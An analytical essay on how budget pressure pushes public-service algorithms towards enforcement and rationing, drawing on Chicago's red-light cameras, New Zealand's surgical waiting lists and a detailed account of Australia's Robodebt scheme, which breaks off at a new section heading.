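# How institutional pressure turns public service algorithms towards enforcement and rationing

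## How an institution can change what a system does

Public agencies and health insurers use automated systems to pay benefits, check claims for errors and match care to need. Since the early 2010s, inquiries and courts in several countries have examined cases in which these systems produced debts people did not owe, false accusations of fraud, or cuts to care people needed. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, spread people's annual income evenly across fortnights and left them to disprove the resulting debts. According to The Conversation, the scheme was launched with a promise to save the budget $2 billion. Some of the systems in these cases used machine learning, while others, including Robodebt, applied a few fixed rules.

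The agencies that run such systems usually have more than one job. In the Netherlands, the unemployment insurance agency and the Social Insurance Bank must both serve citizens and enforce the rules, including by fighting fraud, and they use algorithms for both duties. *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare* (Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe) traces how the agencies' priorities shifted with the political climate. They moved towards efficiency and fighting fraud in the early 2010s, towards carefulness and service by the early 2020s, and lately back towards efficiency, with AI and staff shortages as the new reasons.

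An agency can follow such a shift without changing a system's code, because repurposing is a change in what an institution uses the system to achieve. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) describes a close equivalent in political science called conversion, in which political actors redirect an institution or policy towards purposes beyond its original intent. Its example is the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, which Congress meant to break up business trusts. Corporations persuaded federal courts that union organising was also a "restraint of trade". The paper contrasts conversion with drift, in which people deliberately keep a rule the same while circumstances change. For example, the US minimum wage loses value when Congress does not raise it with prices. A cap on care spending would lose value in the same way if nobody raised it as carers' wages rose.

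### Enforcement and rationing

Public service systems tend to move towards either enforcement or rationing under pressure to save money. Enforcement means using a system to find, accuse or penalise the people it serves, or to recover money from them. Rationing means using it to limit how much service or money people get, to keep spending within a set total.

Chicago uses cameras to fine drivers $100 for running red lights. It used to issue these tickets only if the yellow light had lasted at least 3.0 seconds. In 2014, while changing contractors, the city lowered that minimum to 2.9 seconds without announcing it. According to the ABA Journal, an American lawyers' magazine, the change generated 77,000 additional tickets, worth $7.7 million at face value. The yellow lights themselves had not changed, although the magazine's headline attributed the tickets to shorter ones. The city's inspector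 general, in an interview quoted by Streetsblog Chicago (2014), said that only the standard for whom to cite had changed, and that nearly all of these drivers had still broken the law. The city agreed to restore the old minimum. In 2017 it also lengthened the grace period after the light turned red from one-tenth to three-tenths of a second. DNAinfo (2017) reported the city's estimate that this rule would have cut the previous year's tickets by 29 percent and its fines by about $17 million. These changes don't prove that Chicago wanted the money, but they show that adjusting a setting most drivers had never heard of by fractions of a second can greatly change the number of tickets.

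New Zealand's waiting lists for planned surgery are an example of rationing. Doctors score each patient on standard criteria, and patients above a threshold get a place on the list while the rest go back to their family doctor. Ideally the threshold marks the point below which clinicians think surgery unnecessary. *A messy reality* (Derrett, Cousins and Gauld, 2012) examined 1,199 news stories about the system from 2000 to 2006 and found that many hospital boards, faced with growing numbers of referrals, raised the number of points a patient needed. Between 2001 and 2005 the mean score of adults who had heart and chest surgery rose from 33.5 to 46.4, and in general surgery from 77.5 to 87.9. Those averages come from a newspaper, and they could also have risen because patients were sicker or because doctors scored more generously to get them onto the list. But the boards also removed patients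 who had scored above the threshold, which is harder to explain by anything except a shortage of capacity. A patient's place on the list came to depend partly on how much surgery the hospital could provide, as well as on need.

### Function creep, goal displacement and plain error

Function creep is the gradual use of data or a system for purposes beyond the one an institution set it up for. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, gives a narrower definition: what a data-processing system is properly there to do changes, and the change is "imperceptibly transformative" and so open to dispute. Koops argues that it differs from ordinary innovation partly because there is no debate, since people mistake a change in kind for a small extension and nobody has to justify it.

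Repurposing is broader than function creep. It can be sudden and public, and it can happen while the official purpose stays the same. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, says that function creep means a system begins to do more than before, whereas many welfare systems contain both support and control from the start, and the balance between them shifts. Suppose an agency checks its payments for overpayments and underpayments, then stops looking for underpayments. It has added no function, but the system has changed for the people it pays because the checks no longer look for money they are owed.

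Some critics think the idea of creep is misleading. Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, argues that it makes repurposing look like an exception, when algorithmic systems are normally built to be repurposed. That seems right for face recognition or a large linked database, but less so for a questionnaire about whether someone can wash and dress. European data protection law aims to prevent creep by requiring organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to process them further in incompatible ways. The rule is much less useful against an agency that can truthfully say it is still "paying the correct amount" and has only become harsher about it. Naarttijärvi (2022), in *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks*, describes a similar gap in surveillance law, where the aim of a power stays largely the same while its safeguards weaken,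 often on the argument that they made the power ineffective.

Goal displacement occurs when a measure of success replaces the goal itself. The sociologist Robert Merton described an older form of it, in which officials come to treat obedience to the rules as the point of their work, so that "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". One of his examples in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957) is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused him citizenship because his time in Antarctica with the American expedition broke the required five years of continuous residence.

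In a modern agency, the figure that displaces the original goal is often a sum of money. A savings target is the amount that a budget or business case expects a measure to save or recover, and staff can count it before the next budget. Dedyaev argues that welfare systems slide towards control because agencies can easily report recovered money and detected violations, but have no figure for a crisis that never happened. New York's labour department, for instance, publicised more than $36 billion in "prevented fraud" but could not document the figure when state auditors asked. Dedyaev's evidence is six American systems that he chose and coded alone, and two of them complicate the claim. Los Angeles County and Washington State built ways to measure the harm they prevented, and could then report it. Goal displacement can lead to repurposing, but it can happen without anyone deciding on it, since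 staff who pursue the figure may sincerely believe that they are still doing the original job.

A system can also change through plain error, as happened with Chicago's cameras. At one intersection in 2011, the speed at which a car triggered the camera fell from 15 miles per hour to as low as 5 for about seven weeks, which added 1,618 citations. At another, a broken detector may have missed as many as 45,444 violations over four and a half years. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Review of Red Light Camera Program Management* (2014) found no evidence that the city or its contractor had manipulated the programme to raise more fines, but could not rule this out because maintenance records were missing. The first fault brought in extra fines, while the second, larger one cost the city money. A fault deserves more suspicion if it always favours the institution, or if the institution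 discovers it and leaves it in place because of what it brings in. In the second case, it is no longer an error.

### The systems and their settings

These systems are of three broad kinds. A rule-based system applies instructions that people wrote in advance, such as "if income exceeds this sum, reduce the payment by that much". A risk-scoring model is a statistical or machine-learning model that ranks cases by how likely they are to be wrong or fraudulent, based on past cases. A needs assessment tool is a structured questionnaire with a scoring rule that estimates how much care a person needs. The arithmetic can be very simple. In many of the surgical scoring systems that *Managing surgical waiting lists through dynamic priority scoring* reviews, designers pick the clinical factors, weight them in consultation with clinicians, and add up the points. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) describes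 how Idaho used an algorithm to set individual budgets for disabled people in a home-care programme under Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes.

Whichever kind of program it runs, an institution can get very different results by changing the settings around it: the threshold for action, the evidence required, what happens when a person does not reply, the penalty, how the program can be overridden, and how its output is used.

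Of the ways an institution can change what a system does, moving the threshold is the easiest to see. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) varied the threshold on a risk score between 3 and 6. The model flagged a smaller share of people at higher thresholds, even though their scores stayed the same.

An agency can treat a mismatch between two databases as a reason to ask an employer for payslips, or it can treat the mismatch itself as a debt. The second choice creates a reversed burden of proof, meaning that the person must disprove a debt or accusation instead of the agency having to prove it. How the agency interprets silence then matters a great deal, because letters go to old addresses and some people are too ill or frightened to answer. The agency may treat no reply as a reason to telephone, or as an admission. Silence can also bind people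 who are not accused of anything. In Illinois's Medicaid managed care, Dedyaev notes, an algorithm selects a health plan for a person who doesn't choose one, and that person cannot freely leave the plan after ninety days.

The penalty determines how much a mistake costs the person flagged. The same flag can lead to an interest-free repayment plan or a fraud fine several times the debt.

An override lets a trained person replace the system's result with their own decision. If there is no override and nobody examines the case, the decision is fully automated. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) defends the override in RisCanvi, a tool that Catalonia uses to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending, and cites research in which such assessments were most accurate when trained professionals could overrule the model. But Ben Green's 2022 survey of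 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, which Dedyaev cites, found that the oversight often gave no meaningful control. Staff will not often overrule a system if they have two minutes per case or must explain every disagreement to a manager.

Finally, an institution can change what a system does by using its output for a different purpose. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how American judges use one family of risk scores to choose among releasing a defendant, releasing them under supervision, setting bail and detaining them before trial. Los Angeles County uses a risk model built on data from several agencies to find people who may become homeless and offer them help. If the model flags someone by mistake, that person gets help they did not need. A county could use much the same ranking to decide whose claims to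 investigate, and the same mistake would then put someone through a needless investigation.

### A worked example

An invented example shows why money influences these settings. An agency suspects that some people have received too much benefit. Acting on a case costs it *c* = 50 in staff time. With probability *p*, the person really was overpaid and the agency recovers *R* = 1,000. Otherwise, the person is a false positive, wrongly marked as overpaid, and suffers harm worth *H* = 500 in worry, lost time and perhaps a missed rent payment. Assume for now that nobody pays a debt they do not owe.

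An agency that counts only its own money acts when *pR* is greater than *c*, which means *p* must exceed 50/1,000, or 5%. An agency that also counts the harm acts when *pR* − (1 − *p*)*H* is greater than *c*, which means *p* must exceed (*c* + *H*)/(*R* + *H*), or 550/1,500, about 37%. A large group of cases falls between those two figures, and these cases pay for themselves but do more harm than good. At *p* = 10%, a thousand cases bring the agency a net gain of 50,000 and do 450,000 worth of harm to the 900 people who owed nothing.

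Now let automation cut the cost of a case from 50 to 5.

| What the agency counts | Acts above, when a case costs 50 | Acts above, when a case costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own money | 5% | 0.5% |
| Its own money and the harm | 36.7% | 33.7% |

When an agency counts the harm as well as its own costs, cheaper processing barely changes which cases are worth pursuing, because staff time was never the largest part of the total. But if it counts only its own costs, the threshold for pursuing a case falls to a tenth of what it was.

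The calculation so far assumes that the agency gains nothing from false accusations. Under a reversed burden of proof, some wrongly accused people will pay anyway, because they have lost their payslips or cannot face disputing the claim. Let *q* be the share of wrongly accused people who pay. The agency's gain per case becomes *pR* + (1 − *p*)*qR* − *c*. With *q* = 0.3 and *c* = 5, this comes to 295 + 700*p*. If nobody owes anything, *p* is zero and the agency still gains 295 per case. Each wrongly accused person loses 800 on average, 300 in repayments they didn't owe and 500 in harm.

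Accuracy is also worth less to the agency than before. Raising *p* by ten percentage points used to bring in another 100 per case and now brings in 70. The agency has even less reason to check cases carefully. If it went back to spending 50 on a case, and this cleared every innocent person, it would lose 50 on a case where nothing was owed instead of gaining 295. Its accounts would show it 345 worse off for sparing someone a loss of 800.

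The same calculation applies to rationing, where *R* is the cost of the care withheld and *q* is the share of wrongly refused people who never get the refusal reversed. That share can be much higher than 30%, because a refusal stands unless the person acts to reverse it. When *q* = 1, the accuracy term disappears, so cutting an hour of care that someone needs saves as much as cutting an hour they don't need.

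The example leaves out two things that are supposed to stop this: appeals, which cost the agency money, and refunds of false debts, which courts sometimes order. In the case where nobody owes anything, however, the agency would have to refund more than 98% of what it had wrongly collected before the gain vanished, leaving aside the cost of handling disputes. Lawsuits can do more. If a court made the agency refund everything and also pay each wrongly accused person 500 for the harm, the agency's own calculation would match the fuller one and it would stop at 33.7%. This fits Dedyaev's argument that who bears the cost of false positives matters most. But a saving appears in this year's budget, while undoing the automated fraud findings of MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment insurance system, took nine years and a $20 million settlement by his count.

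Officials within an agency also have different motives, and their decisions can affect budgets other than the agency's. The officials who set a threshold may get none of the recovered money, some will refuse to send a letter they think is unlawful, and a tribunal with its own budget may bear the cost of appeals. An incentive also doesn't prove that anyone acted on it, so whether budgets caused the harm in a given case has to be established from the documents in that case.

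## Robodebt: how a data check became an automatic debt scheme

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It had several official names. Services Australia, the agency that now pays those benefits, lists four successive versions, including the Online Compliance Intervention. It was a rule-based system in which a program compared two sets of records, did a division and applied fixed rules to the result.

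The Department of Human Services (DHS) ran Centrelink, the office that pays benefits, and the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for benefits policy and law. Enough of their emails and drafts survive to follow the idea almost day by day. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the overview of its findings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later re-examined the drafting of the proposal, using new interviews.

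### The check before 2015

The Social Security Act 1991 bases an Australian's benefit on what they earn each fortnight, so that someone who earns nothing in one fortnight gets help for it, whatever they earned earlier in the year. Recipients report their earnings to Centrelink as they go. Their employers report only total earnings and a period of employment to the Australian Taxation Office (ATO), and that period can be as broad as the whole financial year.

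For some years before Robodebt, DHS had compared the two records. A mismatch could mean that someone had under-reported their pay, but it could also come from an employer's imprecise dates or from pay periods that did not line up with Centrelink's fortnights, so DHS treated it as a reason to investigate. Each year staff selected about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient to check for a simple explanation and, if there was none, required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. DHS decided whether to raise a debt only after these steps.

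Income averaging, which officials also called "smoothing", spread a year's income evenly over the year and had a small part in the older reviews. The Royal Commission found that officers used it in limited circumstances, often when the recipient agreed that the average matched their real earnings. DHS officials described a somewhat wider practice. One wrote in April 2015 that staff already averaged "as a last resort", when they could not find or reach the employer, or when the employer or the recipient had not supplied the information. A recipient who agreed that their pay was steady had given evidence about the fortnights in question, which staff lacked when a recipient did not answer. If the DHS description is right, the older practice already shared some of the later scheme's fault of averaging without such evidence, although an officer would at least have looked for something better first.

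Staffing limited the number of these reviews. The comparison for the 2013–14 financial year identified 260,000 people, and DHS estimated in November 2014 that it could review about 30,000 of the riskiest cases that year.

### What averaging does to a truthful report

Suppose a person earns 2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and does not claim a benefit. The job then ends, and for the other 13 fortnights of the year they earn nothing, claim a benefit and truthfully report zero income. Under simplified rules, a recipient can earn 150 a fortnight before the benefit falls (the "free area"), and each further unit of income reduces it by 0.60 (the "taper"). The person earned nothing while on the benefit, so they were entitled to the full amount and owe nothing.

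The employer has told the ATO that the person earned 26,000 and has given the whole year as the period of employment. Averaging divides 26,000 by 26 and assigns 1,000 to every fortnight, including those in which the person had no job. The calculation for each fortnight on benefit is then

0.60 × (1,000 − 150) = 510

and over 13 fortnights the invented overpayment comes to 6,630. Robodebt could add a penalty of 10 percent, which would bring the bill to 7,293.

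If the employer had given the right dates, the program would have assigned $2,000 to each of the 13 working fortnights and nothing to the rest, and shown no debt. The result therefore depends heavily on dates that the employer had no need to state precisely and that the recipient may never have seen.

Averaging can also miss real overpayments. If someone is on benefit all year, earns 300 in every second fortnight and reports none of it, they are overpaid by 90 in each of 13 fortnights, or 1,170 in total. Their average income is 150 a fortnight, which is within the free area, so averaging finds no debt.

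Averaging works in some cases. If a person on benefit earns 400 one fortnight and 600 the next, the true reductions are 150 and 270, which add up to 420, the same total as for two fortnights at 500. The ups and downs cancel as long as the person is on benefit for the whole period and their income never drops into the free area or rises so high that the benefit stops. Many recipients do not meet these conditions, since people mostly claim these benefits because their work has stopped, or comes and goes. The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford recalled in Austaxpolicy that when he first wrote about the method in 2017, he thought that Centrelink "couldn't possibly have done that".

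### The backlog becomes a saving

The Liberal-National Coalition won government in September 2013 with budget control and debt reduction second on its list of priorities. In July 2014 its social services minister, Kevin Andrews, proposed a committee to plan how the government could recover money people owed it, including through data matching and online services.

On 14 October 2014, officials from DHS and DSS met to discuss measures for the next budget. A DHS manager reported afterwards that they had talked about "the large number of matches we create with no capacity to complete". Ten days later a colleague counted 866,857 of these matches for the three financial years from 2010–11 to 2012–13. DHS documents generally call them customers, but the Royal Commission calls them instances of possible overpayment, so someone with mismatches in two years may be in the figure twice.

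By 12 November DHS was considering a new kind of review for this backlog. It would calculate debts automatically from ATO data "without verification from employers", while the riskiest cases would still get the traditional review. Mark Withnell, DHS's general manager for business integrity, thought it would save nearly A$1 billion over four years. By 9 January 2015 the estimate was A$1.2 billion gross, which, according to a draft brief, would more than cover the cost of all the department's other proposals.

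That estimate works out at nearly A$1,400 for each of the 866,857 matches, including any that turned out to involve no debt. According to DSS figures, 803,266 compliance reviews of all kinds in 2013–14 produced debts of A$356 million, or about A$440 per review. The comparison is rough because the two groups differ, but the backlog would probably yield less per case, since staff had already picked out the most promising files. The Royal Commission similarly thought DHS had assumed that hundreds of thousands of unexamined discrepancies must contain a comparable number of debts, when the 20,000 or so files reviewed for each year had probably already yielded most of the money.

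DHS had also tested averaging on old records, and 94 percent of the 2010–11 cases it analysed came out with an overpayment. A list of assumptions accompanying the draft proposal in December recorded that smoothing increased debts by 13.06 percent. That increase was a warning that the method might be inaccurate, but in a costing it would appear as extra revenue.

Scott Morrison became social services minister on 23 December 2014, and a week later he asked the head of DHS for advice on protecting the "integrity" of welfare spending, particularly against fraud. In a January interview he said that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Most of the savings DHS could offer him came from its existing proposal to go through old discrepancies in reported earnings, which are not the same as fraud. The two still went into one package, and the Royal Commission noted that people often mentioned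 them together, "not coincidentally". It also heard evidence that welfare fraud was tiny.

### How the legal warning disappeared

On 7 November 2014 a DSS policy official wrote that averaging "does not accord with legislation", that the resulting debts could be wrong, and that he could not see how the government would defend them in court, particularly when DHS had the power to ask employers for the real figures. On 18 December a DSS lawyer agreed, more cautiously, that a debt worked out this way "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Nobody at DSS passed either opinion on to DHS before Christmas.

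At first DHS was fairly open about the difficulty. In its brief of 15 January 2015, it described the smoothing method, complained of the "current cumbersome process" of working out income fortnight by fortnight, and admitted that the proposal would require changes to policy and perhaps legislation. DSS sent written objections on 20 January.

Two days later officials from both departments discussed them by telephone. Andrew Whitecross, a policy manager at DSS, said that averaging alone could not establish that someone had been overpaid in a given fortnight. He said DHS could use it to spot possible discrepancies, but only for people who had been on benefit for the whole period the tax data covered, and that small discrepancies were not worth investigating. Limiting it to those people would have ruled out the person in the example above, who was on benefit for half the year. According to Whitecross,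 whose account nobody contradicted, Withnell did not dispute any of this. He replied that DHS lacked the staff to collect the information and would not reach A$1.2 billion if it left out the small discrepancies and the people who had been on benefit for only part of the period.

This is the best evidence that the savings figure shaped the design. DSS had described a way of using the match that would have avoided many false positives, and the objection was that it would reduce the savings too much. The evidence rests on one official's memory of a telephone call, but documents from the same day are consistent with that account. At 4:27 that afternoon, Withnell sent his deputy secretary, Malisa Golightly, a revised attachment that no longer mentioned smoothing or the need to change the law.

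The reference to the law was restored because DSS insisted, but the description of averaging was not. DSS also wanted a lower savings figure, because A$1.2 billion was the most that people could conceivably owe and DHS was unlikely to collect it all, but DHS kept the A$1.2 billion. On 23 January Withnell observed that DHS could do the work under existing arrangements, "just at a higher cost", presumably by reviewing cases much as it had before. Golightly replied that they might keep this option "up our sleeve" as a contingency.

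DHS finished its formal brief to Morrison, the Executive Minute, on 12 February. According to James Cook University's *Justice for Robodebt*, a set of slides that summarises the minute, the brief kept several parts of the original proposal. The ATO data would be primary evidence and "not just the trigger for a compliance review", and recipients would have to supply evidence if they thought the data was wrong. The brief also still included the 866,857 cases, the A$1.2 billion and DSS's advice that the measure would need new legislation. Morrison signed on 20 February, agreeing that DHS should develop the proposal and keep working with DSS on changes to policy and law.

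Such a law would have been hard to pass because it would have had to change, retrospectively, the basis on which people had claimed benefits years earlier. The Royal Commission thought it would certainly have met opposition in Parliament. Marise Payne, the minister in charge of DHS, had already made a note on 2 February about what the government could do without legislating. Serena Wilson, a DSS deputy secretary, later testified that Golightly told her around 25 February that Morrison wanted the measure in a form that needed no legislation. Wilson said she answered that DHS could not change how it calculated income without legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission made no finding of corrupt conduct against Morrison.

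On the morning of 27 February, Withnell and a colleague met two DSS managers. Withnell said in evidence that he told them the revised proposal would not use averaging to calculate debts, and one of the managers confirmed this. Withnell's colleague did not remember hearing it and said it would have surprised him, because he had always understood averaging to be the essence of the plan. Withnell then had DHS staff amend the draft for Cabinet. They deleted an explanation that the assessment would spread income reported by the ATO evenly over the period of employment. In its place they wrote that the new approach "will not change how income is assessed", and they noted in the checklist that it required no legislation. In 2026 the anti-corruption commission found that Withnell had intentionally misled DSS.

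The proposal still involved 866,857 cases, and the expected gross saving fell only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have believed averaging had been dropped. The anti-corruption commission, however, concluded that two of the DSS managers probably did not know, even in August 2015, that DHS was calculating debts from ATO data alone. They may have taken an assurance at face value. But a real change of method would have meant far more work for each case, and the almost unchanged saving gave them a reason to ask how DHS planned to pay for it.

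DSS officials continued to raise the legal question, recommending on 4 and 5 March that a note be added to tell ministers that the proposal might, or would, need legislation. DHS did not add it. The officials who handled the draft may have believed that no new law was necessary, or they may have misread the government solicitor's advice that the spending in the proposal needed no legislation. That advice did not address whether the debts would be lawful.

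On 25 March 2015, the measure went to Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee, which decides what goes into the budget. It was part of one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio. Ministers on the committee sat for hours at a time over several weeks and worked mainly from short summaries, so they were unlikely to discover a method that even the full document did not mention. They approved the measure, and in May the government announced the whole package, which it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure.

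### From mismatch to debt collector

DHS tested the process with staff during 2015 and launched the full online version in September 2016. It worked roughly as follows.

1. A program compared the income that employers had reported to the ATO with the income that the person had reported to Centrelink, and picked out discrepancies.
2. DHS sent the person a letter, by post or through their online government account, telling them to go online and confirm or correct the employer's figures.
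3. If the person supplied details that DHS accepted, the program used those. If they did not reply, could not prove what they had earned, or simply agreed with the employer's total, it divided that total evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given.
4. The program recalculated the benefit for each of those fortnights. Wherever the averaged income was high enough to reduce the benefit, it counted an overpayment. The sum became a debt, to which DHS could add the 10 percent penalty under the name of a "recovery fee".
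5. DHS took the money out of the person's current benefit or, if they no longer received one, demanded a repayment plan. It sent debt collectors after people who did not respond, and it could take their tax refunds.

The summary in *Operation Myrtleford* describes the averaging as part of finding the discrepancy, before the letter was sent, but this order made no difference to people who never replied.

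The table sets this process beside the older reviews.

| | Older reviews | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| A mismatch with ATO data | Gave staff a reason to open the file | Became a debt unless the person explained it |
| Pay records | Staff could require them from the employer | The person had to find them |
| No answer from the person | Staff could still go to the employer | The program averaged |
| Averaging | Limited, and often with the person's agreement | Automatic when DHS had accepted no other figures |
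| Period | Reviewed annually | Went back about five years |

In an ordinary case, therefore, nobody any longer had to read the file, talk to the recipient or ask the employer before DHS raised a debt. DHS intended most cases to run online from start to finish, with fully automated decisions. Minutes of a meeting in August 2015 record plans to automate debt recovery and even appeals.

The scheme also shifted the burden of proof to recipients. DHS had legal powers to get pay records from employers but largely stopped using them, and recipients had to produce records they had never had reason to keep. Centrelink's own advice, on its website, was to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had since gone out of business, and some recipients did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on welfare. barnoldlaw (2022) reproduces a shift worker's account from a Senate committee's report.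 The worker had three rates of pay and often did not know when the next shift would be. Centrelink told the worker to guess each fortnight's earnings, and later raised a large debt. The worker handed over some payslips but said that this "didn't change a thing".

The expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. DHS left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online. Many letters went to addresses that were years out of date. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 percent of people made contact, so before the online launch DHS had good reason to expect that it would average the income of most of the people it wrote to. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had been through the online scheme.

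Replying to the letter did not always help. It asked people to check their employer's figures, and those who recognised their total pay for the year confirmed it. Nobody warned them that the program would then spread that total over the whole period the employer had given, even if they had worked for only part of it.

Two emails from 2015 show how the role of averaging changed. On 24 April a DHS official asked a colleague responsible for the income test to approve the new process. He said that staff already averaged as a last resort, and that using the method "upfront" would spare employers some red tape. She replied on 1 May that she supported the plan as long as people had the chance to declare their income for each fortnight "and apportionment is the last resort". The program met her condition in a sense, because it averaged only after the person had had a chance to reply. But in the older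 reviews officers had averaged after trying and failing to get the facts, and the new process did not require anyone at DHS to try.

### Was there a service to repurpose?

Robodebt was a savings measure from its first draft, rather than a service that budget pressure later spoiled. In March 2015, when the Prime Minister's department commented unfavourably on the proposal, Payne's chief of staff attributed this to the formatting, which had listed the measure as a "spend" when it should have been a "save". In November 2015, before the online system existed, DHS proposed adding another 780,000 people to the scheme, in a paper with "Savings Option" in its title.

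The benefits system, the data match and the occasional use of averaging all existed before Robodebt. DHS used the match to look for overpayments, so it was already a form of enforcement, though a person made the decision and DHS had to find the evidence. In 2015 the comparison of records stayed much the same, but DHS began using the result to establish that someone owed money, rather than to choose which files an officer should read. DHS repurposed both the match and averaging, in the sense used here, and built Robodebt out of them.

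Officials also had motives besides the budget. The earliest emails concern a backlog, and some officials seem to have wanted to spare employers paperwork. A department with more mismatches than its staff could review would have wanted a quicker method under any government. But the department could have worked through fewer cases, paid for more reviewers, or limited averaging to the people for whom Whitecross thought it could serve as a first check. Each option would have reduced the backlog somewhat, but none would have produced A$1.2 billion at the price DHS was offering.

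## Robodebt: why the warnings did not stop it

Lawyers at DSS advised in December 2014 that averaging might not be a lawful way to work out a debt, but the government kept using it until November 2019. In between, staff, welfare groups, tribunal members and an outside law firm raised much the same objection to the program, which was simple and rule-based. The Royal Commission traced what happened to each warning, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) condenses its findings.

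### Warnings inside the departments

DHS had evidence against averaging before Robodebt began. In 2014 it compared debts calculated by averaging with the same debts calculated by hand, and just over 95 percent differed, though some of the differences may have been small.

DHS received only an outline of the 2014 legal advice. DSS did not usually share legal advice unless asked, because officials worried about losing the privilege that keeps it confidential. The Royal Commission doubted this reasoning, because the privilege belongs to the Commonwealth as a whole and departments can exchange advice without losing the privilege. If DSS had attached the advice to the budget proposal, another department or a minister might have asked why it no longer applied.

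In the 2015 pilots, far more people failed to respond than the budget costing had assumed. DHS staff drafted a brief on the results for Kathryn Campbell, the department's head, but an email that November recorded Withnell's advice that it was "not progressing to the Secretary". The Royal Commission saw two possible explanations. Either Campbell had heard the results and preferred not to have them in writing, or her staff were afraid to give her bad news.

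From early 2016, Colleen Taylor, a DHS compliance officer, told her supervisor, an internal help desk and then her director that the new process did not gather the information staff needed to investigate a mismatch properly. On 25 January 2017 Campbell assured staff by email that DHS had not changed how it assessed income. Taylor wrote to her the same day. The Royal Commission found that Campbell's assurance was false and that she had failed to engage with what Taylor told her.

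### A saving already in the budget

In September 2016 DHS moved from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week. By December the media were full of stories about people with demonstrably wrong debts, many of whom had first heard of them from a debt collector. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, wrote to the human services minister, Alan Tudge. It objected to averaging and to the demand for old pay records, and pointed out that DHS was adding penalties without establishing that it had reached the person.

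That same month the government extended the scheme to three more financial years, the last of which had not yet begun, so it was counting on savings from mismatches that did not exist yet. These savings contributed significantly to its plan for a balanced budget. The government budgeted for savings of A$4.772 billion over the life of the scheme, and anyone who proposed stopping it would have had to explain how to replace them. The Royal Commission found that the focus on savings within DHS meant that "it was never an option to stop".

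Tudge made some changes but kept income averaging and the reversed burden of proof. From early 2017 a member of staff had to take a manual step before the program averaged anyone's income, and for some months DHS suspended averaging for people who had received a letter but not finished their review. The Royal Commission accepted that he wanted the system to work better and believed that Cabinet's decision bound him, but it found that he also wanted to spare the government embarrassment. It described his use of recipients' information in the media, which discouraged others from complaining, as an abuse of power. He did not order a full review even after he knew, by July 2017, that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families had named the scheme as a factor.

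Much of the public argument was about an error rate. DHS reported that about 80 percent of the people it wrote to in the second half of 2016 turned out to have a debt, and critics called the other 20 percent mistakes. DHS denied this, saying that the letters only asked for information. Both sides understated the scheme's errors, because DHS had calculated many of the debts in the 80 percent by averaging.

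### Legal advice in early 2017

On 6 January 2017 the acting head of DHS asked for legal advice on averaging. The department had been using averaging to raise debts for about 18 months without legal advice of its own. Four days later Mark Gladman, a DHS lawyer, told a colleague that the arguments in favour were "weak". He urged DHS to consult the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's own legal practice, according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023).

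DHS did not do so for another two years. The Royal Commission found that Campbell had officials stop work on the request because she feared the Ombudsman might learn the scheme was unlawful. It also found that Annette Musolino, the department's chief counsel, knew how weak the arguments were but never put this in writing, because she knew her superiors did not want to hear it. The Commission did not accept Musolino's evidence that she had relied on a colleague to collate the lawyers' views and had not read one of the key opinions.

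Campbell also brought in the consultants PricewaterhouseCoopers, who had almost finished a critical report by June 2017. The Royal Commission concluded that she decided DHS should not receive it. The Commission inferred these findings about motive from emails and from what people failed to do.

### What DSS told the Ombudsman

In January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry into the scheme, including whether it complied with the law. The DSS officials who met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January knew about the 2014 advice but did not mention it. Two days later one of them asked Anne Pulford, who had helped write that advice, for a new opinion. Pulford now wrote that DHS could use averaged income "as a last resort" if a person had been given the chance to supply the real figures and had not. She cited no statute or case. The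 Royal Commission concluded that her colleague had put pressure on her.

In February the Ombudsman's office asked DSS for the legal basis of averaging. Staff drafted a reply with both opinions attached, but DSS sent only the new one. The Royal Commission concluded that Serena Wilson had decided to withhold the other. Wilson said she could not recall who had made the decision.

DHS, however, had separately given the Ombudsman the brief that Morrison signed in 2015, which mentioned the need for legislation. When the Ombudsman's office asked about this, DSS handed over the 2014 advice on 1 March and said DHS had since met DSS's concerns by letting people correct the figures. The Royal Commission's overview, reproduced by Tasmanian Times, shows this was untrue, because the original proposal had already given people that chance.

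Deception therefore explains only part of the failure. By March 2017 the Ombudsman had both the original warning and a poor excuse for disregarding it. According to findings quoted in The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, his office could have commissioned outside legal advice but did not. The office gave considerable weight to a letter from the head of DSS, Finn Pratt, who vouched for the scheme's legality without asking what advice his department held. In April the Ombudsman reported that the program's rules accurately reflected the law. For the next two years ministers and officials cited this report against those who doubted the scheme.

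### Tribunal decisions that nobody could read

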